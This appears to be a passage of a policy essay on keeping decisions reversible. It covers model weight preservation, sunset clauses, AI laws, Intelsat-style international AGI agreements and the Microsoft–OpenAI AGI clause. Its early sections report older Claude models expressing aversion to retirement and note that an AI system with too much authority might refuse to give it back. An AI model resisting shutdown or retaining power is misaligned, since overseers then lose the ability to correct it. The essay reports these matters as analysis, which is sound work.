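| Choice | Hard to undo | Easier to undo | Still final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering an AI model | Publish all the weights | Host it, or remove dangerous knowledge before publishing | Harm done with what users could access |
| Retiring a model | Delete the only copy | Store several copies | The time during which nobody ran it |
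| Letting AI systems vote | One vote each, with no limit on numbers | A fixed share of seats for all AI systems | Decisions that their votes have already settled |
| Using a resource | Sell it | Lease it and limit extraction | Whatever the tenant uses up |
| Exploring other stars | Send colonies that can grow | Send scientific probes that cannot reproduce | The launch itself |
| Giving AI systems authority | Let them run the army and courts | Give them narrow tasks and keep trained people in reserve | Orders that they have already carried out |

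Researchers at Anthropic and the AI company AE Studio have worked on a way to withhold dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, when publishing a model. They train the model so that this knowledge sits in separate modules, which the developer removes before release. AE Studio (2026) reports in a press release that the released model behaved as if it had never learned the material, even after simulated attackers tried to train it back in. The company is describing its own work, and real attackers may be more persistent. The method also protects only against dangers that the developer recognizes before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

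Starting with tight control over an AI system is more reversible than starting with loose control, because people can extend authority later, while a system that has too much of it may be able to refuse to give it back. In the document that describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It also admits that it may be imposing restrictions it would regret if it could better verify that Claude was trustworthy.

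The technology behind lock-in could also protect a right to revise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For instance, an AI system could enforce a constitution's expiry date against a president who wanted to ignore it. People would then depend on the system to judge what counts as a fair vote, and a mistake in its instructions could be as hard to correct as the tyranny it was meant to prevent.

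### Storing AI systems so that people can compensate them later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have proposed storing AI systems so that a later society can compensate them. Developers today do not know whether their systems have interests, or how badly they may be violating them. If the systems are kept, people who understand more can work out what the systems are owed and run them again in better conditions. Deleting them may make compensation impossible.

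In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were broadly neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, both of which Anthropic then provided.

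Storing models is cheap, but keeping them available to the public is not, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It also gave the model a place to publish essays, because the model had expressed a wish to share its reflections. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic is not committing to do the same for every model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is due to leave the developer platform on 30 November 2026, and that the company hopes to make past models public again ["at some point"].

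Storing a model's weights does not make every harm reversible. If a system suffered, a pleasant existence later would compensate it but would not undo the suffering. Many copies of a model can also run at once, each in a different conversation, and the weights contain no record of what happened in any of them. Storing the weights may preserve the individual with moral claims if that individual is the model, but if it is one long-running copy with its own memories, developers would have to store those memories too. Storage also does not help people the system harmed, or researchers who needed to study it while it was offline.

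A promise that lasts as long as the company also does not cover what a bankruptcy court would do with the files. An independent archive with its own funding would be safer, although every additional copy increases the risk of theft.

Even a well-kept archive may contain misleading evidence. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight 2026), an essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, reports that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to retirement and that newer ones express much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. They could just as well have a different attitude to retirement, or none at all, and researchers cannot tell which from interviews alone. MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. If he is right, a later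 society that relied on a model's stated preferences could conclude that it owed the model nothing. Storing versions from before such training would let that society compare their stated preferences with those of the later model.

### When doing nothing is final

People who avoid every irreversible action may still cause irreversible damage by waiting, as with delayed climate policy or the "seizers keepers" rule that MacAskill expects in space. Anthropic similarly says that once it has decided to create Claude, "even inaction is a kind of action" in shaping its personality, because Claude will end up with some personality even if Anthropic doesn't deliberately shape it.

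The future will not stay open over long periods unless people act to keep it open. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is about 63% within a thousand years. They therefore think that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever becoming locked in. People who want a long period of reflection would need an institution strong enough to stop others from ending it early and restrained enough not to end it itself.

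We should therefore ask whether the default can be reversed, as well as the proposal. A developer that waits a year before publishing a model loses a year of benefits but can still publish, so waiting makes sense if testing might reveal a serious danger. A government that waits a year while a rival launches probes to claim the stars may have nothing left to decide. That government has more reason to seek a temporary freeze on claims than to wait for a complete theory of who should own the stars.

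## Sunset clauses and reauthorization

A sunset clause is an end date of the kind that Jefferson and MacAskill recommend, and reauthorization is the vote to renew the law. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing, since legislators can extend temporary laws and repeal permanent ones. But that default determines whether the law's supporters or its opponents have to assemble a majority, as it did for the asteroid licence. During a debate on import duties in the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that if the law had no end date, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

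### Why the result depends on the law that returns

Suppose a country gives people a monthly subsidy of $55 for health insurance, and three politicians can each veto any new law. The leader of the lower house wants a subsidy of $30, a pivotal senator wants $50, and the president wants $80. Each accepts a bill only if its subsidy is closer to the amount they want than what people would get without the bill.

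If the subsidy is permanent, it stays at $55, because the president vetoes any cut and the other two veto any increase. If it is temporary, the result depends on the older subsidy that returns when it expires:

| Subsidy that returns | What all three would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Anything up to $60 | The $55 subsidy can be renewed |
| $20 | $20 to $40 | Only a smaller subsidy can pass |
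| $40 | Nothing else | The $55 subsidy lapses |

The leader of the lower house prefers $55 to nothing, since $55 is $25 above the leader's ideal of $30 and nothing is $30 below it. If the amount reverts to $20, the leader is nearly satisfied and will accept no more than $40. If it reverts to $40, the leader wants less and the president wants more, so they cannot agree on any bill.

Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* reaches the same conclusion about the US Congress. The decisive people there include the president, the median member of the House majority and the 60th senator, whose vote is needed to end a filibuster. The paper finds that renewal depends on whether they can accept the underlying permanent policy, not on the temporary policy itself.

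Who writes the renewal bill also matters. If no earlier law comes back into force at expiry, the president could push for $60 and the leader of the lower house could hold out for $30. Underhill and Ayres (2022) mention in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that some scholars have suggested attaching a deliberately bad fallback to force legislators to act. This makes agreement more likely, but gives the most bargaining power to whoever minds the fallback least.

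Expiry is a serious problem for the first law on any subject, because there is no earlier rule to replace it. If a temporary treaty on space resources expired, the states best placed to seize those resources would gain the most, so they could demand better terms for renewing it.

### Do end dates help laws pass?

Legislators often add an end date to win over reluctant colleagues, who then get a second chance to stop the law. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) used bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009 to test whether this works. Underhill and Ayres report that about 31% of the 1,025 randomly selected bills had a time limit, and that 13% of these became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills.

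This gap could be misleading, because sponsors may add end dates to bills they expect to struggle. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the sponsor's number of children, which they assumed affects whether a sponsor uses an end date but has no other effect on the bill's chances. On this basis, *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* estimates that an end date raises the chance of passage by 60%, or by about 20% if the bill already has one. A relative increase of 60% would turn a 5% chance into 8%. However, legislators with large families may also be older or hold more senior posts, which would distort the estimate.

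Underhill and Ayres asked members of the public instead. In autumn 2019, they showed each of 1,639 American adults one proposed law on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The laws on overdoses, for example, came in a liberal version that legalized supervised injection sites, a conservative one that raised penalties for drug possession, and a neutral one that trained people who respond to overdoses. Some participants read that the law had no end date. Others read that it would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, or unless the health department certified that it had worked.

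Neither kind of end date raised support overall. Both raised support for conservative laws but had no apparent effect on support for liberal or neutral ones. Liberals became more willing to accept conservative laws, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal ones, so Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect. They warn that comparisons within each political camp had limited statistical power and that they did not correct for running many tests. The participants were online volunteers, not legislators who bargain professionally.

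End dates may help tax cuts through Congress. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, explains that they reduce the official cost of a tax cut, which makes it harder for opponents to challenge the bill under budget rules. The tax cuts of 2017 were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years with their end dates and $2.2 trillion without them. A legislator who adds an end date for this reason may not intend to reconsider the law. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, argue that legislatures should not use temporary laws merely to overcome opposition.

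### Do legislatures take a second look?

In the Federalist Papers, Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for no more than two years at a time. He expected the rule to make members reconsider whether the country needed an army, and vote on it in full view of their constituents. Gersen cautions that a renewal debate may be less thorough than the original one.

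The length of a law's term affects when people fight over it. If a law ends in three years, its opponents have little reason to push for repeal in the second year, because blocking its renewal is easier. If it lasts ten years, both sides will treat it as permanent until the deadline approaches. Gersen therefore finds no general answer to whether temporary laws take more political effort in total than permanent ones. Temporary laws do move much of that effort to a later legislature.

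The best evidence on what happens to temporary laws after they are passed comes from Israel. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) summarizes a multi-method study of temporary laws in the Knesset. Their share of all legislation rose from 3.49% in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures nearly always renew them. But the study casts doubt on the idea that legislatures use such laws as experiments. A law can expire because its task is finished or because nobody cares about it any more, so a high expiry rate does not show that anyone weighed the evidence.

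Between 1976 and the early 1980s, 35 American states passed laws that would close public agencies unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. Kysar cites a newspaper report that Colorado spent $212,000 on reviews and saved $6,810 by closing three small agencies. Closures are a narrow measure of success, since a review can also improve an agency that survives. Underhill and Ayres cite a survey by Richard Kearney, published in 1990, which found that twelve states had discontinued their reviews, for reasons that included cost, lobbying and little participation by citizens. Kysar writes that states eventually abandoned the vast majority of these broad schemes.

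A 2025 study by Quandt and T. Jones is more favourable. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that the study found sunset laws aimed at agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, though these varied a lot between states. Quandt concludes that end dates work best when legislators believe an agency might close and must actively choose to keep it; if renewal becomes a habit, the date is only symbolic.

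### Kysar's case against temporary laws

Kysar thinks legislatures should normally prefer laws without end dates. Her main worry is that end dates give lobbyists more power. Suppose a tax credit is worth 1 unit a year to an industry, which values each year's benefit at 90% of the year before. A formula that Gersen sets out gives a permanent credit a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units and a five-year credit a value of about 4.1. But if the industry expects an 80% chance of renewal every five years, the temporary credit is worth about 7.8 units. The industry then has a strong reason to reward legislators at each deadline.

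Kysar argues that threatening to repeal a permanent credit is weaker than threatening to let a temporary one expire, because repeal has to pass both houses and get the president's signature, while expiration requires no action by Congress. Limits on campaign contributions strengthen the incentive to keep credits temporary, since a legislator can collect more through repeated donations than through a single large one. Kysar quotes a member of Congress who answered, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" when asked why certain tax breaks were not permanent.

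Temporary laws also make it hard for people to plan. Nobody could rely on a public pension scheme that might end in ten years. Temporary laws take up later legislatures' time as well. In one study that Kysar cites, 56% of committee chairs said that expiring laws significantly constrained their agendas.

Kysar's most interesting objection is that an end date can give an even older legislature control over the present one. Suppose Congress suspends the tax on inherited estates for a year, after which the older law returns, taxing estates but exempting the first $1 million. By then, most members want an exemption of $3.5 million. If they cannot get a new bill past every veto, the $1 million exemption returns, even though most of them would have preferred to keep the suspension. Kysar admits that permanent laws also entrench the choices of the people who passed them, and that it is unclear whether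 temporary or permanent laws do this more.

In *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, Fagan and Faure (2012) find Kysar's case against temporary laws compelling for taxes but think she applies it too broadly. Gersen believes temporary laws are especially useful against newly recognized risks, where legislators are likely to make mistakes and early fears may fade. Kysar makes her presumption against them weaker for emergencies and experiments. These scholars therefore disagree least about laws that governments would pass while still learning about a new technology. But Kysar's warning about lobbying still applies to such laws, because companies that profit from them will lobby again at every deadline.

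### Three American deadlines

The fate of three temporary US laws depended heavily on what would happen if they expired. Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017, including 23 sections that lowered individual income taxes, were due to expire in December 2025, which would have raised taxes. Republicans, who controlled both houses and the presidency, did not want that. They used a budget procedure called reconciliation, which prevents a filibuster, so they did not need 60 votes in the Senate. The resulting law, signed in July 2025, made most of the individual cuts permanent.

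The deadline gave their opponents little leverage. The end date had made the cuts look cheaper in 2017, but in 2025 Senate Republicans measured the new law's cost against a baseline that assumed the old cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost almost nothing. Kysar had warned in 2011 that Congress might change its baselines in this way.

The same majority let the enhanced health-insurance subsidies expire at the end of 2025. Democrats had introduced them during the COVID-19 pandemic, on top of the permanent subsidies in the Affordable Care Act. Subsidies then fell back to the smaller, permanent level, which most Republicans could accept. *Midterm Election Update* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, finds that the expiry raised what people pay and contributed to lower enrolment, though tighter eligibility rules also took effect.

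Estimates of the decline depend on whether they count sign-ups or enrollment. The Los Angeles Times' *Affordable Care Act changes* (2026) reports that 1.2 million fewer people signed up for coverage. The Pulse of NH's *With premiums on the rise, what to know* (2026) reports that the number enrolled in the first two months of the year fell by about 3 million, to 19.2 million. Some people who sign up never pay their first premium, which helps explain the gap.

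Supporters of the subsidies now have to pass a new law. As Henderson (2026) explains in *ACA Subsidies Deadline*, people who want coverage from January 2027 must choose a plan by 15 December, but the new Congress does not sit until 3 January. About 11 insurers have announced that they will leave at least one state's market in 2027, and Congress cannot order them to return even if it restores the subsidies.

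The reauthorization of Section 702, which allows US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, went differently. The president and the leaders of both houses wanted to keep it, but many legislators wanted the FBI to need a warrant before searching the data for information about Americans. A 2024 amendment to require this failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) describes how House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal in April 2026, then an 18-month one, and settled for ten days.

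*A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026) reports that further attempts at a temporary extension failed in June with opposition from both parties. The power lapsed on 12 June. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires Because Donald Trump Tried To Tie It* (2026) blames the president for linking renewal to an unrelated voting bill, but notes that the lapse might be temporary. The model of the three politicians leaves out this kind of dispute because they disagree about only one thing. When legislators can demand concessions on other issues, a law may lapse even if most of them prefer it to the fallback.

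It was also unclear what the lapse would change. Newsmax reported in April that collection could technically continue under existing court certifications, but that telecommunications companies would probably sue if the government forced them to cooperate. A drafter who wants an activity to stop on the expiry date has to say what happens to permissions already granted.

### End dates and reviews in AI laws

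Early AI laws differ widely in what happens if legislators do not act. In 2024, Utah's legislature passed an AI Policy Act, with rules on telling consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and scheduled its repeal for May 2025. In 2025, the legislature postponed the repeal to July 2027. If legislators cannot agree on another extension, the Act will be repealed on that date.

California's law on the most advanced AI models, known as SB 53, took the opposite approach in 2025. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update key definitions, such as which models the law covers. If legislators ignore the recommendations, the old definitions stay in force. A review clause like this gives legislators information, but people who want to change the law still have to assemble a majority.

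The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the law periodically, but the law continues whatever the Commission finds. The Commission's power to amend certain parts of the Act lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Either body can therefore end this power alone, while repeal would need the approval of both. Ending it is easier than repeal, but one of them still has to act. This arrangement suits a power that most people expect to continue but that either body might need to withdraw quickly.

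These differences matter if progress is fast. When a legislature is overwhelmed or deadlocked, Utah's approach removes protections when people may need them, while California's leaves outdated ones in place. A safer default for a law that restrains dangerous uses of AI may be to keep it in force while requiring a vote on it. If a law gives officials exceptional powers, it is safer to let those powers lapse.

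### Measuring a law's life in computation

MacAskill's proposal to set a law's term in computation instead of years would require counting computation much more broadly than existing AI laws do. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act set thresholds for the computation used to train a single model. An expiry clause would have to add up computation across many developers, and probably include what models use after training to answer questions or do research.

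The drafters would have to choose a unit for measuring computing power. Counting arithmetic operations would treat rough and precise calculations alike, although chips can do many more rough ones in the same time. Counting chips would be easier to check against sales records, but it would include idle chips and those doing unrelated work, such as weather forecasting. Cloud companies know how much computing power they rent out, but not always what their customers do with it. An inspectorate could combine their reports with records of chip sales and electricity use, though it would have no access in countries that refused to take part.

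People could delay the law's expiry by hiding computation, or hasten it by running pointless calculations. Suppose the allowance is 15 times what the world uses in the first year, and use doubles every year. The law then lasts four years, because 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. If companies hid half their computation throughout, the law would last only about 11 months longer. To end it a year early, its opponents would have to use more computation than everyone else combined had used in the first three years.

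A wrong forecast would do more damage than this sort of cheating. The same law would last 15 years if use stayed constant, but only about two years and seven months if use quadrupled every year. The clause is meant to be flexible in this way, but that leaves everyone who depends on the law unable to plan.

Better software poses a more basic problem. If developers doubled the efficiency of their software every year without using any more computation, the law would last the full 15 years, by which time AI systems would be doing over 16,000 times as much useful work per year. The clock would therefore respond most slowly to an intelligence explosion driven by software, one of the cases in which people would most want an early review. Inspectors could adjust the count for efficiency, but only by using tests that developers have reason to dispute.

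A more practical law would require a vote when the computation count or a calendar date is reached, whichever comes first, and would stay in force for a fixed period afterwards, such as a year. An error in the count would then move the vote earlier or later, but could not end the law overnight. The drafters would also have to let someone outside the government, such as a court, declare that the count had been reached, because a government that likes the law has a reason to delay the declaration.

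## Scheduled renegotiation

A legislature can renew an expiring law by voting, but the parties to a treaty or contract have to agree again. They can prepare for this when they sign by naming a date or event after which they must reopen the terms. Intelsat, the satellite organization that MacAskill cites as a precedent, began with such a provision in 1964, and its strongest member had far less power after the renegotiation.

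### Intelsat's interim agreements

A 1962 act of Congress created Comsat, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other nations. The US then negotiated with a small group: the European states, which bargained as a bloc, and Canada, Japan and Australia, which it brought in as a counterweight. These countries signed interim agreements in August 1964, only two years after the act (MacAskill and Hadshar, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025).

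Members' votes depended on their use of the system, which the negotiators first estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance domestic calls as well as international ones, which raised the American share because calls to places like Hawaii and Guam were included. The US started with 60.1% of the votes. New members would reduce its share, but the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so it could always block a decision. It also had day-to-day influence because Comsat managed the system.

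For fourteen kinds of important decision, however, the US needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree. On some matters, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

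### The talks of 1969 to 1971

In return for accepting these terms, the allies got a commitment that the US government would convene talks on definitive agreements. The interim agreements required the definitive ones to keep the aim of a single global system, protect members' investments, admit any state that belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, and give every party a say in policy. They left the division of votes to the new negotiations.

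The first conference met in February 1969 and set up a committee to reduce the number of proposals. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, which a working group turned into a draft. Delegates agreed on the text in May 1971, but it took effect only in February 1973, after two thirds of the members had signed. Until then, Intelsat kept running under the interim terms, which spared its customers an interruption but also let the US keep its majority.

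The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), capped any board member's share at 40% of the votes, however much its country used the system. The other members split the excess equally. If the board had twenty members and the US accounted for 52% of use, each of the other nineteen members would gain about 0.6 percentage points.

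The US also lost its veto. If the board could not agree unanimously, an important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the US could keep the other governors from reaching two thirds, but seventeen governors on a board of twenty could still overrule it. To block a decision, it needed three other governors to join it.

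Comsat's management of Intelsat ended in stages. Comsat received a final six-year contract, during which the board studied how to replace it. At least three management consultants from different parts of the world advised the board. The board had to report within four years, and the member states had to choose a permanent structure within five. A director general would take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until its contract ran out in 1979. This gave Intelsat time to hire and train its own staff, and because each step had a deadline, Comsat could not easily stay on by arguing that nobody else was ready.

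### Why the United States accepted a loss of power

The US could have built the system alone. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the first satellite before the allies signed anything. But the government wanted a quick victory in the space race, and it feared that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would build a rival system serving only rich countries. New transatlantic cables might also make satellites less profitable. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, American negotiators expected that they would have to make promises about the later agreements to get control over the early ones.

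The US and the Europeans both thought the American lead would shrink. The Europeans therefore expected to bargain from a stronger position later, while the US wanted to use its advantage early and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The decision the US cared about most, which type of satellite to use, also came early. The US wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth and need simpler ground stations, so that poorer countries could join. Intelsat had already built that system by the time the US lost its majority.

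The US also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, and those countries had votes in the international body that assigned radio frequencies. This may explain why the US kept its promise while it was still ahead. European countries did not launch a communications satellite of their own until 1974, or have their own rocket to launch one until 1979. The interim agreements obliged the US to hold talks, but it could probably have prolonged those talks.

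Some of these conditions would be missing if a country led the development of advanced AI:

- A shrinking lead: if AI systems speed up AI research, the leader may expect its advantage to grow, so a promise to share power later would cost it more than sharing power now.
- Decisions that matter most at the start: a government that controls a superintelligence in ten years' time could probably revisit most of what its partners had decided before.
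- Lasting dependence on partners: the US needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, but it could build its own industry or buy enough chips first. Intelsat's satellites always needed ground stations abroad.
- Separate military systems: armed forces built their own satellites for secret communications, whereas an AGI that does civilian research could also plan cyberattacks or design weapons.

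MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the US may refuse an Intelsat-style bargain if its dominance is growing. They still see reasons for hope, because the gains from AGI could be so large that even a small share would satisfy a partner, and because the US currently depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. Both points make a first agreement easier to sign, but they give a country that has since pulled ahead much less reason to accept a worse one.

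### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat shows governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and that the strongest of them can gain more from doing this than from acting alone. They recommend starting with a few allies and an interim agreement, because this lets governments act quickly and leave their disagreements for later. They do not argue that an international AGI project is a good idea in itself, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the European physics laboratory CERN or the Manhattan Project.

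MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which tentatively favours such a project and drafts a treaty for it. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies are essential for making advanced chips. The US would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that follow its rules and sell the rest to later members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

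The draft treaty is explicitly interim. Its members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline. It also treats amendments as major decisions, so the US, with 52% of the votes, could block any amendment, including one that reduced its share, unless the definitive talks followed a different voting rule.

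The five-year period also seems too long. If AI progress accelerated as sharply as Chan and colleagues consider possible, the allies might have nothing the US still needed by the time talks began. They would do better to schedule the talks before AGI, for example when AI systems first take over an agreed share of AI research.

MacAskill proposes physical safeguards that could partly replace the ground stations as a source of leverage. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the founders would also encrypt the model's weights and split them, so that using them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. These safeguards would fail if the US secretly kept a complete copy of the weights or trained its own model elsewhere. Forethought describes the note as work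 in progress and its details as almost certainly mistaken.

### What can go wrong at the deadline

A fixed term gives the stronger party a chance to rewrite the agreement. Suppose two states run a joint project worth 100 units. When they sign, each could make 20 units alone, so cooperation gains them 60. If they split that gain equally, each gets 50. By the renewal date, one state could make 70 units alone and the other only 5, so cooperation gains them just 25. If they split that gain equally, the stronger state gets 82.5 and the weaker one 17.5, even though neither has broken a promise and the project is still worth 100.

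*Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's legal guide to writing contracts before advanced AI arrives, gives the same warning about changes in bargaining power. But such changes can also make terms fairer. O'Keefe quotes a scholar of investment law on colonial-era companies that had obtained extremely favourable contracts that newly independent governments later had good reason to renegotiate. A deadline favours whoever has gained power in the meantime, whether or not that party deserves better terms.

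The parties may also waste resources improving their position before the deadline, the weakness MacAskill concedes in his own proposal for temporary commitments. Economists often model such a contest by assuming that each side's share of a prize equals its share of the total spending. If two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100 units, each does best to spend 25. Each still gets half of the prize, but together they have spent half of its value. In a contest over AI or space, rivals might also take risks with safety to get ahead.

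Intelsat's design made this sort of contest less wasteful. Members gained votes mainly by using the system more, and they paid for that use, so a country that wanted more influence helped to fund the satellites. Once the largest user reached the 40% cap, more use brought it no more votes. An AI project could similarly give votes to members who pay for safety research or provide computing power to others, although they would then have a reason to exaggerate their contributions.

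### Staggered dates, limits and unwelcome defaults

One remedy is to renegotiate different parts of an agreement at different times. If a fifth of the shares came up for renegotiation every two years, a state that was briefly ahead could rewrite only a fifth of the agreement. Staggering the talks would help little against a lasting lead, because the leader would win each round, though the others would have time to respond. It may not reduce wasteful spending either, because in the model states spend as much in total on five contests for 20 units each as on one contest for 100.

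Limiting how far shares can move reduces waste more effectively. Suppose two states each start with 50 of the 100 units, and a renegotiation can move a share by at most 10. Each state is sure of 40 units, so they compete over only the remaining 20. In the same model, each spends 5 units instead of 25. But the limit also slows justified changes. With a limit of 10 percentage points per round, cutting the American share of Intelsat from 60.1% to 40% would have taken three rounds.

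The parties could also choose a default that both would dislike, such as stopping the project until they agree. As with expiring laws, one side may mind the default less. In the example, that is the stronger state, since the weaker one can make only 5 units alone. The default has to be about equally unpleasant for both at the deadline, which is hard to arrange years in advance.

O'Keefe suggests making the party that would otherwise have the advantage pay heavily if the talks fail. The table shows how this would work if the stronger state in the example had to pay the weaker one 32.5 units.

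| | Stronger state gets without a deal | Weaker state gets without a deal | Division if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 20 | 20 | 50 and 50 |
| At renewal | 70 | 5 | 82.5 and 17.5 |
| At renewal, with the payment | 37.5 | 37.5 | 50 and 50 |

The payment restores the original division, and both states still prefer a deal to failure. But the drafters do not know how far the balance will shift, and setting the payment too high would give the other side the advantage. They could use a formula based on each state's strength at the deadline, though the states would dispute how to measure that strength. The stronger state would also have to deposit the money early with someone it could not overpower, because nobody could collect it later from a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

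### Contracts that later decisions complete

O'Keefe gives three reasons why it is hard to write contracts for a world transformed by AI. The parties do not know which outcome will occur, they cannot list all the possible outcomes, and even an outcome they expect may be unfamiliar. Without a short, complete list of outcomes, they cannot write down what each side owes in every case, but they can let somebody fill in parts of the contract later, within limits they set at the start. O'Keefe calls this "constrained temporal decision transmission" and describes five legal tools for it.

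The simplest arrangement is an option, which keeps a fixed offer open. For example, a landowner might accept $100 in return for promising to sell a plot for $5,000 at any time in the next thirty days. An option lets the buyer learn more before deciding, but the buyer can only accept or decline the offer, so the parties have to know today what they may want to exchange.

A standard, such as a promise to use "best efforts", is more flexible because a court can work out later what it required. But the court needs something to measure the efforts against. One US court accepted a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because publishing has known standards. Another refused to enforce a promise between an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, since it had no criteria for judging those efforts. Drafters of AI agreements face a similar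 difficulty, because nobody has established what a reasonable effort to share a superintelligence would involve.

The law also excuses people from contracts when an unexpected event makes performance impracticable or pointless, but the bar is high. In a standard illustration, a shipowner who has agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran must still deliver it at the agreed price after fighting closes the Suez Canal, even though the voyage grows from 10,000 to 13,000 miles. A similar rule for treaties covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and it cannot end a treaty that establishes a boundary. O'Keefe cites one scholar's conclusion that no state has ever invoked the rule successfully in court. Governments that sign an agreement because they expect AI to transform the world would struggle to argue later that they did not foresee the change.

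Parties can instead promise to renegotiate. In international contracts, this promise usually requires them to share relevant information, explain their proposals and avoid unnecessary delay. They also must not create "established facts" during the talks. This rule would stop a state from launching probes to claim star systems while diplomats discussed who should own them. But states may start competing for position years before the talks, so the drafters would have to make the ban start earlier. And an obligation to negotiate, as one tribunal put it, "is not an obligation to agree".

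If talks fail, the parties can turn to a third party, such as an expert, a standing board or an arbitration tribunal. An expert is usually quicker and cheaper than a tribunal and understands the subject better. However, a party may have to go to court before enforcing an expert's decision, whereas arbitral awards are directly enforceable. O'Keefe advises against naming an individual expert in advance, since that person may have died or developed a conflict of interest by the time a dispute arises. Naming a body that will choose the expert is safer.

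All these tools depend on courts or other institutions that can still make the losing side comply. O'Keefe does not study how legal systems coped with earlier upheavals, so it is unclear how well contracts using these tools would survive one.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI used several of these tools in their agreements. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) compares how the companies described the clause over the years. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too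 vague for a court to determine when a licence ends. OpenAI also had a reason to interpret the definition broadly, since achieving AGI would end Microsoft's rights.

The companies later adopted a more measurable test. According to press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement provided that OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. But this test didn't measure how much human work a system could do, since a company might earn that much from a very popular chatbot that could do only a small part of it. And because the test concerned the ability to generate profits, someone still had to forecast those profits.

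In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel and the end date resemble what O'Keefe recommends. The panel prevented OpenAI from ending the rights on its own, and the date limited how long a dispute over the meaning of AGI could affect those rights. But the panel would act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled when the review could begin.

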